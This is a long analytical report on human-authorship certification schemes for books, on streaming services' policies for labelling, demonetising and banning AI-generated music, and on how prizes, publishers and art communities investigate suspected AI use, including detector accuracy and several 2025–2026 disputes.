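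VerifiedHuman, founded by Micah Voraritskul in 2023, has standards for writers, visual artists and musicians. Creators commit to the standard for their field, and a five-level scale defines where AI stops being a tool and becomes the creator. Joining is free, with optional payments, and nobody scans the work. Illustrators can get a mark from VerifiedHuman but not yet from the Human Authored schemes, which cover only text.

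VerifiedHuman compares itself to Fair Trade coffee, and Dennys compares Books By People to organic food. According to Anthony, such comparisons require a published standard, an assessment of each applicant, control over the logo, and a way to suspend or revoke it. VerifiedHuman relies on a voluntary commitment and does not assess applicants.

| Scheme | Open to | What the mark covers | Check before certification |
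|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Authors of books published in the US | Text | Identity, for non-members; signed licence |
| Human Authored (UK) | Society of Authors members | Text of books from 2020 on | Signed declaration |
| Human Authored (Canada) | Writers' Union members | Text of sole-authored books from 2020 on | Signed declaration |
| Books By People | Publishers | Books | Review of how the author wrote each title |
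| VerifiedHuman | Creators in several fields | Work that meets the standard for its field | The creator's commitment |
| Certificate of Embodied Production | Musicians | Recordings | Assessment against a published standard |

### Uptake and sales

By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles with the Guild. Louise Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that the British scheme had more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books after six months. The Society of Authors' *The UK trade union for all types of writers* puts the society's membership at 12,500, so about 11% of members had joined the scheme. The share of eligible members must be higher, because some members are illustrators or have published nothing since 2020. In Canada, close to 100 of almost 3,000 members had registered by the morning after the launch.

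A registered book may not carry the logo, and nobody has published a count of covers that bear it. Some publishers use it. Caitlin Davies, in *Human Authored*, describes the May 2026 paperback of her book *Private Inquiries* as the first from The History Press to carry the logo. It appears on the copyright page, where a shopper is unlikely to see it before buying.

There is no public evidence that any of these marks increases sales or that ordinary readers recognise one. The Guild calls its certificate a competitive advantage. The thousands of registrations show that writers want the certificate, but not that readers need it too, as the Guild claims. Experiments on AI labels give some reason to expect a small benefit, since readers rate writing slightly higher when they think it is human, but Abel and Johnson found little sign that they pay more for it.

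Retailers could find out fairly cheaply whether a certification logo affects sales. Many certified books were on sale before their authors registered them, so a retailer could compare each book's sales before and after the logo appeared on its page, using similar books that never got one as a control.

### When a mark is informative

A mark helps readers only if people who used AI are less likely to display it than people who didn't. The fee can't ensure this alone, because honest and dishonest applicants pay the same. Rasenberger argues that scammers dislike effort, which is plausible for those who upload hundreds of nearly worthless books. If the mark would add $3 to a book's earnings, a $10 fee deters the scammer, but it also deters an honest poet who sells thirty copies.

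A single AI-written novel with reasonable sales is a different matter. Suppose the mark adds $300 to a novel's profit, and the fee and paperwork cost its author $50. An honest author gains $250. Someone who lied gains the same $250 minus the expected cost of being caught, which includes lost sales, legal bills and a damaged name. If that cost is $2,000, the results are as follows (all these figures are invented):

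| Chance of being caught | Average gain from a false certificate |
|---|---|
| 2% | $210 |
| 12.5% | $0 |
| 25% | –$250 |

If the chance of being caught is below 12.5%, an author who lies to get the mark will profit on average. An organisation that does not read manuscripts will probably struggle to catch that many, unless a publisher's staff or a former collaborator reports the author. The incentive to lie also grows as readers come to trust the mark. If that trust added $1,000 to a novel's profit, the chance of being caught would have to rise to 47.5% to remove the incentive.

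This calculation assumes that every author will lie when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. But many people won't sign a false legal declaration for $210, and an established novelist risks far more than $2,000. The mark can therefore be fairly reliable even with weak enforcement, as long as most AI users are honest, careless or uninterested.

How far a reader should trust it depends on who joins. Imagine 1,000 new books, 300 of which AI wrote.

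| Human authors who join | AI users who join | AI-written share of marked books | AI-written share of unmarked books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.5% | 68% |

In the first row, readers learn a lot from the mark about the books that carry it, but almost nothing about the rest. Human Authored is probably closest to this case at present, although nobody knows how many false certificates there are. In the second row, readers learn nothing from the mark, because AI books are as common with it as without it.

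### Objections and replies

Some authors fear that readers will suspect any book without a logo. Graham Edwards (2026), in *Proud to be a Human Author*, supports the British scheme but can't register most of his books because they came out before 2020. The Society replies in its FAQ that a missing logo does not imply AI use. This is fair at current uptake, since the AI-written share of unmarked books rises only from 30% to 35% in the first row of the table. But if four-fifths of human authors joined, readers would be right to suspect most unmarked books. Authors who can't join would suffer most, so the Society's plan to admit non-members is important. The Guild has no date limit, which seems wiser.

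Critics also dismiss self-attestation as an honour system. The Guild answers that publishing already relies on signed promises, since every author with a book contract warrants that the work is original and no publisher verifies this first. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a publisher usually works with an author for months, has an editor read her drafts, and can withhold part of her advance, while the Guild has only her name and perhaps $10. Even a publisher's safeguards can fail, as Hachette found with *Shy Girl*.

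John Degen of the Writers' Union of Canada says in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that the declaration is a promise to the reader and was never meant as proof. This accurately describes most of these marks. Such a promise is worth something when readers already know the author, but they have less reason to rely on a stranger's promise, and strangers' books are the ones they most need help judging.

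Honest authors are also at risk if an editor secretly uses AI or a rule is unclear. The Canadian union says it can't advise members on whether a particular book qualifies, so authors have to judge for themselves. Heavier penalties would discourage liars, but also careful people who aren't certain whether their editors used AI.

The $10 fee has also drawn complaints. The Guild says the fee pays for identity checks, software and enforcement, and that legal costs can easily reach six figures. Charging it for all of the first 5,000 titles would have raised $50,000, but members, who pay nothing, had registered most or all of them. The fee looks too small to fund much litigation, so the threat to sue probably depends on the Guild's general funds.

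The number of rival logos may be the most practical difficulty. A reader could see Human Authored, Books By People and VerifiedHuman logos in one bookshop, each with its own definition of human work, and an author who fails the strictest can choose a looser one. The Society of Authors is trying to reduce the confusion by persuading writers in other countries to adopt Human Authored, which it presented in Brussels in June 2026 at a meeting of more than 80 delegates from 27 countries.

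Agreement on a label won't come easily. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), a news item from an AI software company, reports that Belgian publishers are considering a mark, while Austrian publishers have rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable. Instead, the Austrians adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use to their publishers, so publishers get the information they need but readers see no logo.

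## Labelling, demonetising and banning AI music on platforms

A "human-made" logo helps only people who look for it, but a music streaming service can act on AI songs even if its listeners never think about the subject, because it decides which songs to accept, recommend and pay for. Several services have used these powers since 2025, and the French company Deezer has published the most figures about the results.

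### Four measures and their costs

Most streaming services pool their subscribers' money and divide it according to each rights holder's share of streams. Each stream of an AI song therefore slightly reduces what other musicians earn, whether it comes from a listener or from a program that plays songs to collect royalties. Services have four main ways to respond.

| Measure | How it works | What people can still do with the song | What a musician loses through a mistaken flag |
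|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Listeners see that AI made the song | Find it, play it and earn from it | Some goodwill |
| Removal from recommendations | Playlists and suggestions skip the song | Search for it, play it and earn from it | New listeners |
| Loss of royalties | The service pays nothing for streams | Find it and play it | Income |
| Exclusion | The service deletes or rejects the song | Release it elsewhere | Everything on that service |

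A label affects only listeners who see it and care whether a song is AI-generated. Experiments with song labels suggest that some pop fans care, but someone who leaves a playlist running while she cooks won't look at the screen. Removing AI songs from recommendations changes what she hears without her doing anything. Demonetising a song keeps it available but stops paying the uploader for it. This puts pressure on the uploader instead of the listener, but the pressure is weak if he earns most of his money on other services.

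All four measures need either an honest declaration or a reliable detector, and detection errors matter more as the measures get harsher.

### How Deezer finds and tags AI songs

Deezer began using its own detection software in January 2025. According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the software searches recordings for traces, most of them inaudible, left by music generators such as Suno, Udio and Riffusion. Deezer says the software misses about two AI songs in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made song in 10,000. The company sells the software to other organisations, so it has an interest in reporting low error rates.

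Cynthia Zhu, who proposed the human-made checkbox for distributors, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that no detector can reliably determine whether a person sang a song. She and Deezer could both be right, because Deezer looks for fully AI-generated songs and doesn't usually tag those in which a person used AI for some parts.

Deezer leaves songs it detects as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Since June 2025 it has also shown listeners a tag on albums with at least one fully AI-generated song. It tags albums instead of songs to reduce the risk of misclassifying a song, so listeners can't tell from the tag which songs a person made. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reports that Deezer no longer stores high-resolution copies of AI songs.

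Deezer withholds royalties for streams that it considers fraudulent, whether AI or a human musician made the song, but not merely because a song is AI-made. In July 2026, the company also announced that it would delete songs linked to fraud and songs that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

### Uploads and listening on Deezer

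The number of AI songs reaching Deezer doubled between January and April 2025, as Music Business Worldwide's *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer* reported, and kept growing. In the table, the September figures come from Deezer (2025), and the January 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The rest come from other Deezer announcements. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

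| Date | AI songs per day | Share of all uploads | Other songs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI songs have added to other music instead of replacing it. Some of the recorded growth in AI songs may come from better detection, since Deezer has worked on recognising music from generators for which it has no examples. At the error rate Deezer gives, its software would wrongly flag fewer than ten human-made songs a day.

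AI music's share of listening is far lower. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts fully AI-generated music at 1% to 3% of streams, the same range Deezer gave in April. Up to 85% of streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent.

Out of 1,000 streams on Deezer, 10 to 30 are of AI songs. If 85% of those are fraudulent, 8.5 to 25.5 are fraud and 1.5 to 4.5 come from real listeners. This calculation combines a 2026 figure for AI's share of streams with a 2025 figure for fraud. In its April announcement, Deezer also repeated what seems to be an older estimate, that up to 70% of AI streams are fraudulent. On that estimate, 3 to 9 streams in 1,000 come from real people listening to AI songs. By either calculation, AI songs are less than 1% of what people choose to hear on Deezer, though they make up about half of uploads.

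In October 2026 Deezer announced a filter that will remove AI songs, albums and artists from a user's search results. It promised the filter by the end of the year.

### What listeners told Deezer

Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in October 2025. The sample covered eight countries (the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan), with quotas to match each country's population (Deezer, 2025).

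In one test, participants heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97% could not tell which were which. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% passed, so the songs probably misled people, or the test allowed them to answer "don't know". Other songs might have given a very different result. Still, listeners can't reliably identify AI music by ear, which strengthens the case for labels.

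In a first survey, 80% agreed that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a second survey of 9,000 people, in which 80% wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The share who thought fully AI-generated songs should stay out of the main charts rose from 52% to 60%. Opinion hardened most in the United States, where only 37% considered AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points in a year, compared with 61% in Brazil.

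Among respondents, 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted its use for production, mixing or mastering.

45% of streaming users in 2025 and 41% in 2026 said they would like to filter out AI music. Once the filter exists, Deezer can compare those answers with the number of people who switch it on.

Deezer also reports that 74% of streaming users believe their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Among people who joined from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one such song. These are different groups, and one song is a low threshold, but many listeners are evidently wrong about their own playlists.

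### Tidal's royalty rule becomes a ban

Tidal, a smaller streaming service known for high-quality audio, announced on 29 June 2026 that it would pay no royalties for "wholly" AI-generated music. The company told 404 Media that "wholly" meant generative AI had made every component of a song (*Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*).

Tidal's *AI Policy* says the company chose this narrow definition to avoid false positives and planned to cover "substantially" AI-generated music as detectors improved. Musicians could dispute a flag through Tidal's support staff, who might consider evidence of how the song was made. The policy says both the labels and the loss of royalties start on 15 July, but Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* dates the loss of royalties from the June announcement.

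By late November, Tidal had tagged about 27 million songs under the policy and automatically removed more than 65,000 that it suspected of copying real artists' names, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026).

AI uploads continued anyway. Over the 90 days before 24 November, 43% of the songs that reached Tidal were wholly AI-generated, and on 6 November the share passed 60%. Musicians and spammers usually upload through a distributor, which can send the same song to many services at once. An uploader who loses Tidal's royalties can therefore still collect from its larger rivals, and saves nothing by leaving Tidal out.

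On 24 November Tidal announced that it would ban wholly AI-generated music from 9 December. It expects to delete about 29 million songs by the start of 2027 and to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day. Listeners could already hide AI songs in the settings, as GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out, but the ban also stops those who want to hear wholly AI-generated songs from playing them on Tidal.

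Few listeners will notice, because 96% of the tagged songs had no streams in the previous three months. The other 4% is still about 1.1 million songs, though some of their streams were probably fraudulent. Boles notes that the decision would have been much harder for a service where AI songs had a real audience.

Mistaken flags are now a bigger risk for human musicians, who can lose the release as well as the royalties. Tidal uses detection software from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive puts its false positive rate below 0.02%. At that rate, the software could wrongly reject up to 22 of the roughly 110,000 human-made songs that reach Tidal each day.

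Tidal's existing catalogue is a larger worry. Boles cites an estimate that the 27 million tagged songs are 6.3% of everything on Tidal, which implies about 400 million others. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, up to 80,000 of those could be flagged by mistake. Tidal could protect many of them by exempting recordings released before music generators existed. None of the news reports Boles consulted described an appeals process for the ban.

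### Bandcamp relies on reports

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, adopted a broader ban in January 2026. The rule, quoted in Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), prohibits music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" and the use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. According to Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs*, Bandcamp asked users to report violations and may remove music on suspicion alone.

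Users can report only music they have come across and doubted, so an AI album with no listeners could stay on Bandcamp indefinitely, whereas Tidal's software would check it on arrival. Reports can also be wrong, given how badly people did in Deezer's listening test. But a person who reviews a report can consider drafts, credits and the artist's history, so Bandcamp can at least try to judge "substantial" use, which Tidal still considers too difficult for its detector.

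An unnoticed AI album also does less harm on Bandcamp. The site has no shared pool of subscription money, so other artists lose income only if a fan buys the AI album instead of their work. The ban therefore has less to do with protecting royalties than with the kind of shop Bandcamp wants to be. CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Bandcamp's general manager, Dan Melnick, calls it an "artist first platform".

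### Two labels from the record industry

The Recording Industry Association of America and the global record-company federation IFPI announced two shared labels for recordings on 10 July 2026. Associations of independent record companies, the organisation behind the Grammys, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign joined them. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program* (2026) defines a recording as "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced all or the primary portion of its creative elements. An AI lead vocal or one key AI instrumental performance is enough to meet this definition.

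An "AI-Assisted" recording is substantially human-made but uses generative AI for some expressive elements. People must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here*, the proposed icons are a capital "AI" and a lower-case "ai", so listeners would have to learn what the difference in case means.

These definitions draw the line in a different place from the rules at Deezer, Tidal and Bandcamp.

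| Song | Deezer and Tidal | Bandcamp | Industry label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator makes all of it from a prompt | Fully AI-generated | Banned | AI-Generated |
| A person sings over an AI-generated backing track | Not covered | Probably banned | AI-Generated |
| A band adds an AI-generated string part | Not covered | Probably allowed | AI-Assisted |
| A band performs lyrics that a chatbot wrote | Not covered | Probably allowed | None |

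A singer who uses an AI backing track could carry the industry's stronger label and still earn full royalties on Tidal. A band that uses a chatbot's lyrics needs no label because the scheme currently covers only recordings, not lyrics, composition, videos or cover art.

The labels are voluntary. In July their sponsors said only that they would be available "in the near future", and planned to work with streaming services and distributors to introduce them. A detector can help identify fully generated songs, but only the people who made a recording reliably know whether AI generated the strings.

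Apple Music had already taken a similar step in March 2026, when it introduced tags that record labels and distributors apply to a song's recording, composition, artwork or video. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* describes the tags as voluntary at first and later required for new music. The composition tag could cover lyrics written by a chatbot, which the industry's AI labels do not cover. Boles reports that by November Apple was moving to a visible "Made With AI" label, which matches neither of the industry's terms.

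### Spotify and the charts

Spotify has been more cautious. In August 2025 it was taking no steps to label AI music, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). A month later it announced that it was helping DDEX, a body that sets data standards for the music business, develop AI disclosures for song credits. Spotify said it would not use the disclosures to push songs down its rankings.

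In *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter*, Wieduwilt reports that those disclosures were still voluntary in mid-2026 and that listeners could not filter out AI music. Spotify has since added a badge for AI-generated artist profiles and a tool that lets artists block AI uploads under their names. The tool addresses impersonation, which harms a particular musician, but does not restrict other AI music. Spotify has a commercial reason to avoid treating AI as a defect, because it agreed with Universal in May 2026 to offer licensed AI covers and remixes.

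The official charts have taken a firmer position. On 30 July IFPI (2026) published principles under which a song made with AI can enter a chart only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- The AI service it used is lawful and properly authorised.
- The song is substantially human-made.
- There is no concern about manipulated streams.
- The recording complies with the law, including on copyright and personality rights.
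- Releasing the song doesn't breach the AI service's terms.
- Listeners can see that it used AI, as any law or industry labelling standard requires.

The last condition gives artists some reason to use the voluntary labels, because those who hide their use of AI risk losing their place in the chart. The first condition reflects the interests of the record companies, which are licensing AI music services and want to keep songs made with unlicensed ones out of the chart.

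IFPI has applied the principles to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working to extend them to more than twenty others. Australia's ARIA chart began applying its version on 31 August 2026. According to DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026), ARIA can remove a song from past charts and revoke a number one award, and artists can challenge a decision with evidence of how they made the recording. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, urged radio stations to change their codes. Chart rules can affect established musicians a good deal, but they don't affect someone who uploads thousands of songs that nobody plays, because those songs don't chart.

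### Why listening stayed small

Deezer credits its own measures for keeping AI music to 1% to 3% of streams, but the share would be low even without them if few people wanted to hear the songs.

The best evidence for low demand is a comparison between services. A Digital Music News note accompanying *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) describes consumption of AI music as largely similar on Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify. These services have very different policies, so if the note is right, Deezer's exclusion of AI songs from recommendations can't explain most of the gap between uploads and listening. The unplayed AI songs on Tidal also suggest low demand, but they would be stronger evidence if compared with the share of new human-made songs that go unplayed, because most unknown musicians struggle to find listeners too.

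Recommendations may matter more for the few AI acts that find an audience. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, reached Spotify users through the personalised playlist Discover Weekly and has had millions of listens. Deezer's policy is designed to prevent that kind of growth. Deezer (2026) reported in June that 43% of people switching to it already had AI songs in their playlists, and by October the figure was 57%. So AI songs are reaching more people on other services, even if they remain a small part of what those people play.

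Fraud control probably protects musicians' income more than any rule about AI does. Suppose Deezer had €1 million in royalties to divide by share of streams. AI songs would collect €10,000 to €30,000 if every stream counted, but roughly €1,500 to €4,500 once Deezer excluded fraudulent streams. A rule like Tidal's would keep that remainder for musicians too, but most of the benefit comes from excluding fraud, which would be just as necessary if people had made all the songs.

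None of this has discouraged uploaders. Generating another song costs them very little, and many hope to profit from fake streams, so disapproval from musicians and listeners is unlikely to deter them. Their behaviour is also weak evidence of norms among working musicians, who mostly use AI for part of a song and so fall outside the rules at Deezer and Tidal. The industry's AI labels and the chart rules do apply to those musicians, but services and chart compilers will often have to rely on the musicians' own accounts of how they made a recording.

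## Investigating suspected AI use

Every rule against undisclosed AI use eventually depends on someone deciding whether to believe a creator. A chart compiler has to decide this after asking a musician how she made a song, as does a publisher with a suspicious manuscript or a prize committee whose winner is accused of using AI. In 2026, several well-known organisations had to make this decision in public.

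### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | The work resembles AI output more than human work | Rare false alarms, and many misses when AI only rewrote a human text |
| Drafts and layered files | The work developed over time | A cheat can fake them, and some honest creators keep none |
| Live demonstration | The creator has the necessary skill | Skilled people can use AI too |
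| Stylistic reading | There is a reason to look further | People also write clichés and draw bad hands |
| Confession | The creator used AI | It may cover only part of the use |

A confession is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, but it often covers less than the accusation. Jerry Falade, for example, says he used AI for research but not to write his novel. Drafts are usually the next best evidence because they concern the disputed work itself, whereas a live demonstration produces a different work under different conditions.

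### How much a detector score proves

Most of the year's literary disputes involved the detector Pangram. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents and caught about 97% of the fully AI-generated ones. One of the twelve authors works for Pangram, but other tests also found few false positives. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts (0.02%, with a plausible range up to 0.11%). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

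The meaning of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of the works being checked that AI wrote. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels and detected AI in more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the novels. The rate might be 1% among entries to a prize for established poets.

Suppose a publisher scans 1,000 manuscripts and Pangram catches 97% of the AI-written ones. The table shows the results at both base rates. Its last row uses a false-alarm rate of 1%, which a weaker detector might have.

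| False-alarm rate | Wrongly flagged if AI wrote 20% | Share of flags that are wrong | Wrongly flagged if AI wrote 1% | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.11% | 0.9 | 0.5% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 8 | 4% | 9.9 | 51% |

The 10% figure assumes 10 AI-written manuscripts and 990 human ones. On average, Pangram correctly flags 9.7 of the AI-written manuscripts and wrongly flags 1.1 of the human ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If fewer manuscripts were AI-written, the number of wrongly flagged authors would hardly change, but there would be fewer correct flags, so the wrong ones would make up a larger share.

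At the measured rate of 0.02%, a publisher that scanned 1,000 manuscripts a year would wrongly flag an honest author once every five or six years, much less often than critics of detectors tend to suggest. That rate applies only to Pangram's "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a much higher false-alarm rate when "mixed" labels also count as AI use.

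Missed AI use is a bigger weakness. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records that Pangram's maker advertised an earlier version as 99.98% accurate on AI-generated text. But when AI had rewritten human abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5% to 45.2% of them fully human, depending on the field. A "fully human" result therefore doesn't rule out that someone used AI to polish a draft.

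Scanning another of the writer's stories with Pangram adds little, because if her natural style resembles AI output, Pangram may well flag that story too. A second detector is more useful, but it may give a different result. Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 newspaper articles through Pangram and its rival GPTZero, and the two differed on 118.

### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. By mid-2025, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor was arguing that AI had written it. Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* lists the user's evidence, which included adjectives before almost every noun, frequent similes, descriptions in threes and overused words. The discussion spread to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Ballard replied that she had written the book herself, but that an associate had edited it and might have used AI.

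Hachette released the novel in Britain that autumn and sold about 1,800 copies there, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew of the accusations, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them online.

In March 2026 *The New York Times* took its evidence to Hachette, which withdrew the book soon after. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that about 78% of the novel was flagged as AI-generated. Ballard again denied using AI herself and told the newspaper that her editor had. She refused to give details because she was pursuing legal action, and said her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

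Hachette said it had conducted a thorough and lengthy review, but did not say definitively whether AI had written the book. Readers have seen neither the review nor the editor's changes. The changes matter more than the score, because a novel could score 78% whether its author generated most of it or an editor ran her chapters through a chatbot. Comparing the text before and after the edit could show which happened.

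Wall points out that the withdrawal looks like a finding of guilt even though it may reflect only doubt. McIlroy, quoted in Publishers Weekly, complained that Hachette had cancelled Ballard "without a chance to defend herself" in public. Hachette may have questioned her privately, but it could also have suspended sales and said a review was under way.

### The Commonwealth prize and Granta

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize accepts only unpublished stories and judges them anonymously. It attracted more than 7,800 entrants in 2026. On 12 May the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners, as it had every year since 2012. Readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove".

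Kejera (2026) notes in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that critics then ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram without the authors' permission. According to Scroll.in, Pangram flagged Nazir's story and two others, one as 100% AI-written and one as 88%. Sharon Aruparayil, who wrote the story that scored 88%, told The Independent that it had "only human hands and eyes on it" (*AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*). She gave the organisers material showing how the story had developed.

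*Granta*'s response drew the most ridicule. In a statement, its publisher, Rausing (2026), said the magazine had asked Claude whether Nazir's story was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but picked out passages that didn't fit this conclusion. Rausing wrote that "perhaps we never will know", acknowledged that Claude's critique might be biased, and kept the stories online until the organisers reached a decision.

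Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* "was not naive, but just a few months early", because the best chatbots of autumn 2026 match Pangram in their tests. That judgment is generous, because a chatbot's opinion is useful only to someone who knows how often it gives the same answer about human-written stories, and Rausing's statement doesn't include that figure. She deserves more credit for not treating the chatbot's answer as proof.

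The organiser, the Commonwealth Foundation, refused to use detectors. Its director-general, Farook, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that uploading unpublished fiction raised concerns about consent and ownership, and that the prize had to operate "on the principle of trust". The Foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories. Nazir won the overall prize eight days later (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

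The consent argument was sound for thousands of unpublished entries but weak for the winning stories, which *Granta* had already published. The Foundation could have asked the accused authors for permission to scan their work. If the detector's result then conflicted with the drafts, the Foundation could have explained why it trusted the drafts. Sceptics might have found that more convincing than silence about the score.

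Nazir says he wrote six or seven drafts, often dictating a few lines at a time into his phone, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*. Working this way leaves different records from drafting in Word, so an investigator needs to ask how a writer works before deciding which records the writer should have.

*Granta* no longer publishes the prize's winners.

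### The Caine Prize examines the drafts

In October 2026 *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that had just won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI. In *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), he also objects to treating a change of style as evidence, since writers can improve a great deal in five years.

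The prize's trustees investigated for a month, interviewing Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts, such as when he created and edited each file. The Caine Prize reported four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of work, and said he had developed the story between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stood.

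This inquiry was stronger than the Commonwealth Foundation's in one respect, because the prize hired an outside specialist and published some of the specialist's findings. But the summary doesn't explain why Pangram flagged the story. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), *The Atlantic* defended its report by noting that the same detector had classed all 25 previous winners as fully human. That is good evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely misclassify African prize fiction, though it can't exclude a rare error on one story. Nobody has published error rates for reviews of drafts, so it is hard to say how much weight such reviews should have when they conflict with a detector.

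In September the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, investigated a novel by Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, although he denied using AI.

### Proving it by drawing live

Artists who take commissions in China have developed a harsher test, the *AI duidu*. It is a bet in which an artist accused of using AI draws a new picture on a livestream while other people judge whether she could have made the disputed one. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. All were women aged 18 to 32 from one online community devoted to anime-style characters.

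Disputes usually start with details such as a necklace that breaks off or an extra finger. One commissioner described finding a highly finished element with no underpainting in a layered file, which keeps the stages of a drawing separate. Either side can then propose a bet. They agree on rules and usually give an intermediary a stake of two or three times the artist's normal fee.

The accuser often reveals the subject only once the livestream has begun, so that the artist can't prepare an AI image to copy. Streams usually last about two hours, though some have run overnight. Recognised artists and experienced commissioners then compare the technique with that of the disputed picture and vote. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

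The interviewees described 20 bets, some of which may overlap. Accusers won ten, eight fell through, two were still in progress, and none had ended with the artist cleared. One participant guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever vindicated themselves this way, and another thought this was because people seldom challenge artists whose work looks sound.

A livestream can expose someone who lacks the skill to have drawn the disputed picture, but it can't show whether a skilled artist used AI to save time, and a stand-in could do the drawing. An honest artist may also draw badly with hundreds of people watching. One drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her, and another was allowed only five minutes for toilet breaks. A third thought she would win by finishing a drawing by hand, and learned only after losing that the rule was different. Refusing is also risky,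 because many people treat a refusal as an admission.

Artists who lose can be blacklisted and lose commissions, and commission platforms can remove their certification. Artists can also suffer without a verdict. One woman's bet was called off, but the online abuse became so bad that she went to the police, who opened a case. Shen and colleagues warn that harm can persist after an accusation proves unfounded because the community has few ways to restore a reputation. They had no cleared artist to interview, so they could not measure this. But Kundizeza's experience supports their warning. He told NPR that some people still trust the Pangram result over the inquiry.

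Most participants defended the practice anyway, mainly as a deterrent. They also said commission platforms examine too little of an artist's process to settle such disputes.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Readers who suspect AI seldom investigate. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight mostly non-fiction categories. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer alleged AI authorship and flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. Its scores agreed closely with a human check of 50 reviews. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

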